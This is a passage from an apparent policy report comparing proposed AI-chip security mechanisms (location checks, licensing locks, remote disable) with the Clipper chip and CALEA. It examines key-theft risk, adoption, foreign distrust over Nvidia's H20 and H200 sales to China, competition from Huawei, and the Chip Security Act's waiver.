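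Location servers rank last overall because they cannot stop a chip, but a break-in there may be a greater threat to honest owners than a stolen licence key. A group like Salt Typhoon, which copied court-order information, might well target the register of chips, and replacing a key would not make those records secret again.

### Keys that have held

Defenders of chip controls can reasonably object that these cases leave out the keys that stayed safe. GlobalSign, another certificate company, created a root key in 1998 that browsers were still accepting more than 25 years later, and it is not known to have been stolen. In September 2011 a hacker who claimed responsibility for the DigiNotar breach said he had broken into GlobalSign too. GlobalSign stopped issuing certificates for about a week and found an intrusion into a web server, but no evidence that the intruder had reached the signing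 systems. The root key for DNSSEC, which protects the internet's directory of names, is also not known to have been stolen since the system began in 2010.

These examples show that not every valuable key leaks, but they are less useful for estimating how often one will. Suppose 50 comparable keys had each lasted 20 years without a theft, or 1,000 key-years in total. By a standard statistical rule, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3% a year, which is roughly 3% over ten years. That risk might be acceptable for a location server, but it is harder to accept for a key that could stop most of the world's advanced AI chips. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any theft.

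The keys with good records have mostly been easy to isolate. GlobalSign and the managers of the DNSSEC root rarely use their keys and keep them off the internet, and the DNSSEC managers also require several people to be present when the key is used. DigiNotar's signing systems were reachable from its office network, and Microsoft's consumer key served a login system that ran all day. A regulator could keep a licence key offline too, but could hardly do the same with a disable key meant for emergencies.

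Defenders can add that chip owners already depend on the manufacturer's firmware-signing key. Malicious firmware signed with that key could do anything a disable command could, and perhaps also read the owner's data. Such keys can be stolen, and in 2023 criminals published some taken from the computer maker MSI. The security firm Binarly reported that some of these matched values permanently fixed in the hardware, which MSI could not change on machines it had already sold.

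But a thief with a firmware key still has to get the altered firmware onto each chip, and a careful owner can test an update on a few machines before installing it on the rest. A remote-disable command removes that chance to catch the attack because it is designed to work without the owner's agreement. A licence-signing key adds less danger for honest owners, especially if the manufacturer guards it as well as its firmware key. If a new government office held it instead, the key's safety would depend on that office's security, and the FBI's breach in 2026 is a reason not to assume that security would be adequate.

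## Why Clipper failed in the market while CALEA was imposed on carriers

Clipper and CALEA were both meant to preserve police wiretapping, but Clipper depended on customers choosing to buy it, whereas Congress required carriers to comply with CALEA. Their records help predict which AI safety mechanisms would be widely adopted, but not whether those mechanisms would be safe.

### The telephone that carried Clipper

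AT&T announced the TSD-3600 in 1992, before Clipper existed. The device was about the size of a paperback and plugged in between the handset and base of an ordinary telephone. It digitized speech and encrypted it with DES if both callers had one.

Officials feared that criminals would use AT&T's encryption device to defeat wiretaps, and they persuaded the company to replace DES with Clipper. According to Blaze, the government agreed in return to buy a significant quantity. AT&T recalled the DES models. Manufacturers could also export Clipper products freely, unlike products with other strong encryption, but no other manufacturer followed AT&T with a full product.

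In *Clipper Encryption*, FBI director William Sessions (1993) described the planned purchase to the White House two months before the public announcement. The government would buy 9,000 devices at about $1,000 each, probably with money from the Justice Department's fund of forfeited assets. AT&T expected to have made 10,000 by April 1993, so the government planned to buy nearly the whole first batch. Agencies were then paying about $2,000 for a comparable secure telephone.

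Sessions was describing a plan, and the accounts of what happened next give no sales total. In *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a photo caption, Blaze writes that the government ended up as the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. doc.surf's encyclopedia article *clipper chip* names the Justice Department as the only significant buyer, which fits the plan to use the department's forfeiture fund.

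### Rival explanations for the poor sales

The public disliked Clipper. Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans in which two-thirds said protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps. When the pollsters told people about Clipper, 80% opposed it. The second figure depends heavily on how the pollsters described the chip, and neither figure shows how many people would have bought an encrypted telephone without escrow.

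Blaze's attack is the least likely explanation. The pollsters found this opposition before he wrote his paper, and his attack only blocked police access, so it gave private buyers no reason to avoid the device.

Price was an obstacle. Shostack (1994), in *Response to NAS Crypto Questions*, reported that the device cost $1,300 that August, so two people who wanted to talk privately had to spend $2,600. But Sessions had expected the government to pay about $1,000 whether the device used DES or Clipper. Price therefore helps explain why few people bought encrypted telephones, but not why they would reject an escrowed one in particular. Price was a bigger disadvantage for Clipper in computers, because ordinary software was becoming fast enough to encrypt files without a special chip.

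Secrecy troubled cryptographers, but ordinary customers might not have realised that the device contained Clipper. Shostack noted that the manual did not mention the chip and the chip was not labelled with the name, although a disclaimer said AT&T was not responsible if the government or anyone else tapped the phone.

Distrust of the key holders better explains Clipper's failure. Senator Patrick Leahy warned at a Senate hearing in May 1994 that even law-abiding people would not want the chip unless the government first won their confidence, according to testimony excerpted by Elon University.

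Distrust does not explain why government employees left most of the devices in storage. They had less reason to fear that the government would listen, and they had not paid for the devices themselves. The disuse suggests that few people wanted the trouble of an encrypted telephone, or that agencies bought the devices to reward AT&T and not because they needed them. Reviewers disagreed about the device's quality. Shostack thought it performed badly at a hackers' conference, where the audience was not neutral, while *Wired* praised its engineering in *Big Brother Calling*.

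Demand was weaker still because both parties to a call needed a device. The United States had well over 100 million telephone lines in the early 1990s. If 10,000 of them had encryption devices, the owner of one would have had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching another by calling a random number. People do not call at random, and a company could have bought devices for all its offices, but a private buyer had to persuade each friend or business partner to spend more than $1,000 as well.

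Sales of an unescrowed version would be the best test of how much escrow hurt demand, but AT&T recalled the DES model too early for that comparison. Blaze knows of five versions with different ciphers, so separate sales figures for each might still settle the question. He blames both escrow and the price for the failure.

Free software partly explains Clipper's failure. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a program for encrypting email and files, in 1991. According to the encyclopedia article, PGP and similar tools made the government's later offers to escrow-friendly software companies largely pointless. That is plausible for software, but PGP did not encrypt telephone calls. The main alternative to a Clipper telephone was an ordinary telephone, which most people thought was private enough.

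Weak demand probably accounts for most of the TSD-3600's failure. Distrust better explains why other manufacturers stayed away, since they could expect a public argument and few extra sales. Schneier, in *High-Tech Government Snooping*, predicted that honest people and criminals alike would choose encryption without escrow as long as they were free to. He also objected that the administration had bypassed Congress by adopting Clipper as a technical standard, whereas the wiretap bill that became CALEA had to pass in the normal way. Adopting a standard avoided a vote on Clipper but gave the administration no power to make anyone use the chip.

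### What CALEA required of carriers

CALEA gave the government that power over telephone companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier's equipment must be able to do four things when the police have a court order or other lawful authority:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's
- provide reasonably available information about each call, such as the numbers involved
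- deliver both to the police at a place outside the carrier's premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's privacy and the secrecy of the wiretap.

Congress also barred the police from requiring a particular design or stopping a carrier from introducing a new service. The Act excluded "information services", and the boundary of that category became important when regulators extended CALEA to the internet. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

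The encryption clause made CALEA much less threatening than Clipper to people who wanted strong encryption. A caller with a DES device could still use it on a CALEA-compliant network, and the carrier would hand the police a recording they could not understand. CALEA preserved the government's access to the line but did not solve the problem of encrypted calls, which Clipper was meant to solve.

The sections that follow the U.S. Code's *Notices of capacity requirements* extend the duty to equipment manufacturers, which must supply the necessary features promptly and at a reasonable charge. They also let industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows a published standard counts as compliant. If the industry fails to produce a standard, or the police think it inadequate, the police can ask the FCC to set one.

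Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to equipment installed by 1 January 1995. If a carrier asks for payment and the government refuses, under the U.S. Code the old equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces it or significantly upgrades it. Carriers generally must pay for newer equipment themselves. The FCC confirmed this and declined to create a national surcharge on customers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. A court can order a carrier to comply and then fine it up to $10,000 for each day it fails to.

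### Twelve years of partial compliance

Carriers complied slowly, partly because Congress at first withheld funding for CALEA. Bob Barr, a first-term Republican from Georgia, blocked every attempt to fund the programme for a year and a half, which left it "penniless and troubled", in the words of the trade publication RCR Wireless. Congress appropriated the first $60 million in September 1996.

The standards took longer. In December 1997 an industry group published one that omitted nine capabilities the FBI wanted. The Justice Department complained to the FCC, which ordered carriers to add six of the nine in August 1999. The industry went to court, and the judges sent four of the six back for reconsideration. The FCC reaffirmed all six in April 2002, more than seven years after CALEA became law.

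About 1,400 carriers asked for more time, and some later sought extensions until June 2006. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) reported the FBI's estimate that carriers had activated the wiretap software on only 10–20% of fixed-line switches, compared with about 50% of mobile switches installed before 1995 and 90% of newer ones.

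The estimate for fixed lines is uncertain. The FCC did not know how many carriers existed, and five carriers the auditors interviewed reported much better results. Together they had activated the software on 2,909 of 5,420 switches, or 54%. One had activated it on none of its 1,900 older switches, and another on all 634 of its own. Several were waiting for the government to pay, but all five said every newer switch was ready.

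The fines played no direct part in this, because by March 2006 the government had never asked a court to enforce CALEA. The FBI explained that the old equipment legally counted as compliant and that extensions covered the newer equipment. An industry representative took the lack of cases to mean that no carrier's failure had deprived the police of important evidence. Local police replied that they did not seek a wiretap order when they knew the carrier could not execute it.

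CALEA seems to have spread mainly because carriers bought new switches, and manufacturers had to offer wiretap features for them. The FBI helped by paying manufacturers directly for software that carriers could use without charge. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), the FBI spent $451.7 million of the CALEA fund on this software and only $7.5 million on installing, activating and testing it. Congress took back most of the rest.

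This wide adoption does not show that CALEA was worth its cost. The auditors credited it with greatly reducing the time it took to start a wiretap, mostly on mobile networks, where almost 90% of interceptions took place. They could not judge whether the software was fairly priced, because manufacturers would not disclose their costs. Their audits also did not put a monetary value on the risk of intruders misusing the equipment, as happened in Greece.

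### Where the AI rules fit

Clipper and CALEA differed in five ways that probably affected their adoption. AI location checks and watermark rules share some features with each.

| Factor | Clipper | CALEA | Chip location checks | Watermark rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | None | Yes | Yes, if the Chip Security Act passes | Yes |
| Firms bound | None | More than 1,000 carriers, supplied by far fewer manufacturers | A few chip designers and their exporters | Many developers |
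| Who pays | The buyer, with the government as main customer | Government for much of the older equipment, carriers for newer | Probably chip companies and their customers | Developers |
| Can users see and avoid it? | Yes, by not buying the device | Not in the network, but they can encrypt | They can see it and disconnect, at some risk | They seldom see it, and can try to remove it |
| Substitute | Ordinary telephones, or PGP for email | Few other ways to make a call | Smuggled chips or foreign suppliers | Open-weight models |

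Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and because Clipper and CALEA differ on all five factors, their outcomes do not show which factor mattered most. Compulsion is the obvious candidate, though CALEA's first twelve years suggest that it works slowly when the government has to pay for old equipment and argue over standards.

At the point of sale, chip location checks look more like CALEA than Clipper. CALEA covered many carriers, but the FBI could obtain most of the software by negotiating with a handful of manufacturers, including Nortel, Lucent, Motorola and Siemens. Advanced AI chips come from even fewer designers, and export licensing lets the government require a location check before a chip leaves the country, without having to persuade each foreign owner to want one.

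The Commerce Department should also be able to move faster than the FBI did. The FCC delayed CALEA's first deadline because no available technology let carriers meet even the industry's minimum standard, but Nvidia's location software is already in use. Chips already sold may be the difficult cases, as older switches were for CALEA, because the seller has less influence once the customer has paid.

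The comparison with CALEA is weaker once a chip has been sold. Carriers ran their own switches and had no interest in hiding suspects from the police, but a smuggler wants to defeat the location check. Foreign data centres may also be able to buy chips from another country, while telephone customers had no alternative. A law could therefore put location software on nearly every legally exported chip and still miss many of the chips it was meant to find.

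Like encryption rules, watermark rules reach many developers, and people can get around them with open-weight models, as they could get around escrow with PGP. But most people do not have to choose a watermark or pay extra for it, because it comes with a popular service they already want. It also works even if nobody else they know uses that service. Hosted models could therefore carry watermarks almost universally. Clipper could never have spread that widely through device sales, because a secure call needed a device at each end.

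The EU's approach to watermarks also gives companies less certainty than CALEA did. Under CALEA, a carrier met its legal duty by following a published industry standard, so the industry had a strong reason to write one. In the EU, a developer may still have to prove that its marks satisfy the law even if it follows the code of practice.

A licensing lock would be compulsory like CALEA but much harder for users to ignore. Telephone customers never noticed the wiretap software in a carrier's switch, so few had a practical reason to complain about it. Chip owners would have to keep renewing their licences, so they would probably resist more strongly, and many are large companies with the money to lobby Congress.

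## Foreign distrust and the turn to other suppliers and open models

Unlike telephone customers under CALEA, foreign buyers of AI chips may be able to switch suppliers, and critics of the Chip Security Act expect many of them to switch. CSIS predicts that governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will look for suppliers they consider more neutral, but it doesn't estimate how many sales could be lost. Some numbers are available from two earlier episodes, the export of encryption in the 1990s and the surveillance scandal of 2013, but most are counts of rival products or forecasts of losses, and very few measure lost sales.

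### Counting foreign encryption products

In June 1999, when American companies still needed permission to export strong encryption, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in the December 1997 version of the survey. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES, and the researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group that opposed the export rules, paid for part of the work.

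The count shows that foreign customers had other products to choose from, but not how many switched or why. Export rules limited the strength of the encryption that American companies could sell abroad, so a foreign bank might have bought a German product simply because its encryption was stronger. Brokat, a German company, took half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. When foreign companies mentioned American policy in their advertising, they mostly warned of red tape and weak encryption.

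A 1998 report by an advisory subcommittee of the President's Export Council, reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues, provides more direct evidence of distrust. The advisers wrote that the government's emphasis on key recovery had "taken a toll on the credibility of U.S. security products". Foreign governments and rival companies were falsely telling customers that every American encryption product had a back door. A government can therefore damage trust even in products that lack the access feature, as Nvidia found in 2025. But the advisers, some of whom came from industry, did not quantify the damage.

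In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count 17 years later. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, and 44% of the foreign products were free. They regarded their counts as lower bounds, so the fall from 805 foreign products to 546 does not mean the foreign industry shrank. They concluded that anyone who wanted to avoid an American or British back door could easily switch.

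Two of the survey's observations fit less well with the idea that a mandate would drive away most customers. Foreign companies rarely mentioned a possible American back door in their marketing, although the survey predicted that this would change if US policy did. The survey also suggested that a back-door law would mainly affect people who did not care enough about surveillance to switch, because American products were the most widely used. It is therefore better evidence that determined people would evade a mandate than that American companies would lose their markets.

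### Forecasts and losses after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained foreign users' data from Google, Microsoft and other American internet companies. PRISM did not require companies to redesign their products, so it was not a mandate like Clipper or CALEA. But it gave foreign customers strong reason to worry that the US government could reach their data through an American supplier.

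Forecasts of the commercial damage soon followed. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. ITIF assumed they would lose about 10% of the foreign market to competitors for the lower figure and 20% for the higher one. It based the 10% on a survey in which that share of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider. James Staten, an analyst at the research company Forrester, thought the losses could reach $180 billion by 2016. His figure also included business that American customers might take elsewhere and that non-American providers might lose because of their own governments' spying. Forrester cut its estimate to about $47 billion in 2015.

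A few lost sales can be linked to the leaks more directly. In December 2013 Brazil chose the Swedish company Saab over Boeing for a $4.5 billion order of fighter jets, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined the Americans' chances. But Saab's aircraft was also cheaper, and the company offered to share more technology. In June 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American carrier Verizon, partly because of the leaks. The network equipment maker Cisco reported in November 2013 that new orders had fallen by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Its executives said the leaks had played some part in China, but demand was weak across many developing countries at the time.

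American cloud companies nevertheless kept growing. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. According to Synergy Research Group, a market research company, European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and was about the same in 2025. American companies might have grown faster without the leaks, and nobody has measured the difference, but customers did not leave en masse. Many who disliked American surveillance evidently still preferred American providers to the alternatives, and the companies reassured some of them by building data centres in Europe and encrypting more of their traffic.

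### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a less powerful processor that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The statement cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". The regulator told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and provide documents. Even if the technologies were mature, that would not prove Nvidia had put them in the H20. Nvidia denied the accusation the same day, and CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies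 Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* noted that there was no public evidence for it.

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs estimated the likely maximum fine for the company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater danger was a formal cybersecurity review. Micron, an American memory chip maker, failed one in May 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products, and companies not covered by the ban also became cautious about buying them.

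In mid-August 2025 Reuters reported that some shipments of American servers contained tracking devices, and CGTN cited this as evidence that "trackers are already here". By then Chinese officials had spent several weeks discouraging companies from using Nvidia's H20 chips. They objected most strongly to their use in government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Sales effectively stopped, and Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

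In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. This time China held up the sales. In January 2026 its customs authorities told agents that the H200 was not permitted, and officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary, according to The Business Times' *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*. The US government licensed more Chinese buyers over the following months. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that very few H200s had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

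China relaxed its position in August and let the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries of H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper processors, a family that includes the H200, in the three months to October 2026. It then stopped, although it still had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That sum would buy about 89,000 H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by the end of 2025.

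### Distrust or industrial policy?

The orders are good evidence that the alleged back door did not deter Chinese companies. The companies placed them within months of the regulator's accusation, and The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted more than 200,000 chips. The Chinese government held back most of the sales.

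The government may have had several motives, and it gave customs agents no reasons. Some of its decisions look like genuine distrust. In January 2026 it reportedly planned to allow commercial purchases of the H200 but bar the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure from using it. A government that feared a hidden switch or tracker would probably impose similar restrictions.

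Other decisions make more sense as industrial policy. Officials considered requiring every H200 buyer to purchase a quota of Chinese chips, which would have helped Chinese chipmakers but would not have made the H200 safer. Keeping most of the licensed chips outside the mainland would not protect ByteDance from a remote shutdown either. Beijing was also promoting domestic chips before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators had been discouraging companies from buying the H20 and urging them to choose Chinese processors.

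American officials gave Beijing another reason to limit purchases, which would hold even if Beijing were certain that the chips had no back door. In July 2025 members of the Trump administration described the H20 as a fourth-rate chip whose sale could slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that dependence on American hardware could discourage Chinese companies from developing their own, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). Some observers also thought Beijing was using the restrictions as a bargaining tactic in trade talks.

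Distrust therefore better explains the limits on government use, while industrial policy better explains most of the limits on private companies. The American tracking proposals probably gave Beijing a convenient public reason for a policy it already favoured. They may also have made the policy stricter, but there is no way to tell by how much.

The dispute is weak evidence about how a location mandate would affect sales elsewhere, because no such mandate applied to the H20 and China is the main country the Chip Security Act is meant to keep advanced chips from. The reaction of buyers in friendlier countries would matter more to Nvidia's business.

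### Buyers in the Gulf, India and Europe

CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they worry about US control through its software. Rising costs have also put buyers off. The example is a reasonable warning about licensing locks and kill switches, but it is less relevant to a location check, which cannot disable a chip. Air forces can also buy French or Swedish aircraft instead, while no European company sells AI training chips on a scale close to Nvidia's.

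Gulf states have accepted strict conditions to get American chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Emirati and Saudi governments want their countries to become centres of AI, and neither refused the chips over the monitoring.

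India and Europe talk more about independence but have also kept buying American chips. India's government subsidises access to tens of thousands of AI processors, mostly Nvidia's, while supporting the development of an Indian one. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that opened in 2025, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The same year, Mistral, a French company that presents itself as a European alternative to American AI developers, announced a data centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips. These purchases show that buyers want the chips, but not whether they would accept mandatory tracking, which no rule required at the time.

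Buyers also faced limits on choosing a Chinese supplier. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI processors could break American export rules. Later that month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project to install 3,000 of them, but her office withdrew the statement within days. Continued purchases of Nvidia chips may therefore reflect American pressure as well as trust.

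A better test has just begun, because Nvidia is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company will also physically inspect chips after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program on the customer's server is open source and can only read data, but it sends that data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can therefore check what the program collects, but they have to trust Nvidia with the data.

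If these neoclouds start buying fewer Nvidia chips, the cause may be hard to identify. New American rules on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot import. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the rules particularly affect businesses in Malaysia and Singapore. A neocloud there might cut its orders because it has lost Chinese customers, even if it does not mind the monitoring. Orders from European neoclouds would probably show the effect of monitoring more clearly, because those companies are likely to depend less on Chinese customers.

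### Why chips are harder to replace than models

Huawei is the most likely alternative to Nvidia for a buyer who wants to avoid American controls altogether. AMD and Google also design advanced AI chips, but the Chip Security Act would cover American companies' exports too. In 2025 the research company SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's largest AI system with a leading Nvidia one:

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
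|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Total performance (thousand trillion calculations per second) | 300 | 180 |
| Performance per processor | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| Electricity use | About 560 kW | About 145 kW |

Huawei's system is faster than Nvidia's because it has more than five times as many processors. Each one does about a third of the work of an Nvidia processor, and the system needs about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing. That may be acceptable in China, where the government wants domestic chips and electricity is plentiful, but it is a more serious disadvantage for a commercial data centre in Europe.

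Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI processors that year, and Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and the H200 was no longer its best product. Chris McGuire, a former US official who favours strict controls, estimated for the Council on Foreign Relations that Huawei's 2025 output had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 2% by 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved.

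Even these figures may overstate what Huawei can make without foreign help. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Designing a leading AI chip costs $500 million or more, and Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Customers who switch from Nvidia also have to adapt their programs, many of which are written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

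Switching to another AI model is much easier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A company that objects to an American developer's shutdown powers or usage rules can therefore run an open-weight model on its own machines and give up only a few months of progress. The gap may be wider for the hardest tasks, since an average can hide large differences between tasks.

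An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A company with a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could download it in a little over two hours. Many programs need only small changes to use a new model, although a careful company would spend some weeks testing it.

To run the model, the company would need at least eight H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each and would cost about $216,000 in total. An open-weight model frees the company from the model developer's rules but not from rules built into the chips. In the 1990s, by contrast, free encryption software such as PGP ran on computers that people already owned.

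The same pattern appears in office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved about 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs in 2025, partly to reduce its dependence on American companies. Replacing its computers' processors with non-American ones would have been far harder.

Users can avoid a developer's shutdown duties by switching to another supplier or an open model, as easily as they can avoid watermark rules or the encryption back doors that Schneier and colleagues described. Chip controls are harder to avoid while Nvidia and other American designers stay well ahead of foreign competitors.

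### How long the lead may last

China's chip industry is growing quickly. Transformer mentioned reported plans to triple the country's output of AI chips in 2026, and in August James wrote that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. Most Nvidia imports were blocked at the time, so this is not evidence that domestic chips would win customers in open competition. An analyst quoted by BGR estimated in January 2026 that about 60% of China's leading AI models still depended on Nvidia hardware.

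How soon Chinese companies can catch up will probably depend on advanced chipmaking machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced kind, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Chinese government hoped to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Eastland explains that the Match Act, which Congress is considering alongside the Chip Security Act, would further restrict China's access to foreign chipmaking tools. If it works, buyers would wait longer for a good alternative to American chips, and American chip controls could stay effective for longer.

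Some buyers may have an alternative sooner. The Decoder reports that Chinese chips are good enough to run finished models. It also says they are not good enough to train large ones, which is too strong, since Huawei said in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of its own chips. Running a model is generally less demanding than training one, and many businesses and governments never train a large model. Huawei could compete for these customers well before its chips match Nvidia's best, provided it has any left to export after supplying China.

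An American mandate could speed this up. Foreign buyers who resent the controls might accept a somewhat worse chip, and their orders would help Huawei pay to develop a better one. The effect should be small for a location check that buyers rarely notice, but larger for a licensing lock, because a foreign government would then have a reason to pay for a backup supplier even if it never expected the United States to refuse a licence.

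### Easier licences and the competitiveness waiver

Supporters of verification propose to counter distrust by offering buyers something in return. CSIS, which is sceptical of a mandate, suggests giving companies simpler access to American technology if they volunteer to verify how they use it. The Commerce Department already had a similar scheme, begun in 2024, that let approved foreign data centres import chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they met security conditions and accepted inspections.

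Huizenga's June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act leaves room for a similar bargain. The Commerce Secretary's first report to Congress must include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips with security mechanisms. The draft regulations must also explain how companies can comply in countries whose laws restrict the transfer of data abroad, but neither provision guarantees anyone an easier licence.

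The offer would be worth most to buyers in the Gulf, who need licences and have sometimes waited a long time for them. Most European companies can generally buy the chips without a licence, so they would take on a new obligation and receive little in return, unless Congress first tightened the export rules and then offered them an exemption.

The Act also contains a safeguard in case customers leave. Every year the Secretary must assess how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. The Secretary can waive any of the Act's requirements after finding that:

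- the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness
- they are inconsistent with US national security interests
- the government's other export-control powers have not dealt with the problems caused by a sufficient volume of foreign chips that the Act does not cover.

The text joins these conditions with "and", so the Secretary apparently has to establish all of them. A few lost contracts or a complaint from Nvidia would not be enough. The Secretary must also give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

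This makes the waiver hard to abuse but slow to take effect. A customer who decides to leave may take a year or more to build a data centre with other chips, and sales figures would show the change only afterwards. By then the customer would have adapted its software to the new supplier and might have little reason to return. Dropping the requirement might not restore trust either. In the late 1990s foreign companies were told that all American encryption had a back door, though most did not, and a chipmaker could have similar trouble proving it had removed a tracking function.

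## How access mandates and chip monitoring have widened

A foreign company that accepts a location check may still worry about what the American government will add to it later. CALEA has the longest record of attempts to expand a mandate, at more than 30 years. The Chip Security Act's record is much shorter, but its sponsors rewrote the bill several times before Congress voted, and the drafts show which powers they dropped and which they kept.

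### CALEA reaches broadband

In 1994 Congress excluded "information services" from CALEA, and the House committee report on the bill named Prodigy, America Online and internet service providers as examples. But Congress also let the FCC extend the law to new services by treating a company as a telephone carrier if its service replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service and covering it was in the public interest.

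The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC in March 2004 to extend CALEA to the internet. In August 2005 the commission agreed to cover broadband companies that ran their own networks, and internet telephone services that could both call ordinary numbers and receive calls from them. It gave them until May 2007 to comply. It reasoned that broadband had replaced the part of the telephone service that people once used to dial in to the internet. On the day it extended CALEA, the commission also classified telephone companies' broadband as an information service under the main communications statute, which freed it from many of the old telephone rules.

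Universities feared they would have to rebuild their campus networks, which they estimated would cost $7 billion or more. Their trade body and several other groups sued, and in June 2006 a federal appeals court upheld the order by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. FCC*. The majority found CALEA ambiguous and accepted the commission's reading as reasonable, partly because the other statute had no clause about replacing telephone service. Judge Harry Edwards dissented, arguing that CALEA plainly exempted broadband as an information service and that only Congress could change that. The order still did not cover most campus networks, because CALEA also exempts private networks.

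The order kept CALEA's purpose of letting police carry out wiretaps they already had legal authority for, and Congress had expected some extension of the law. The order is harder to reconcile with a committee report that named internet providers as exempt. The majority also relied on the doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. The 2006 decision still stands, but an agency that tried to extend another statute in the same way today would have to persuade judges that its reading was the best one.

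### Messaging services stay outside

Officials next tried to extend wiretap requirements to messaging. The New York Times reported in September 2010 that the Obama administration was preparing a bill to require services such as Skype, Facebook and BlackBerry to be able to carry out wiretap orders. Companies that encrypted messages would have had to be able to unscramble them. By 2013 the FBI favoured a version that relied on fines, which would have doubled daily if a company left them unpaid for 90 days.

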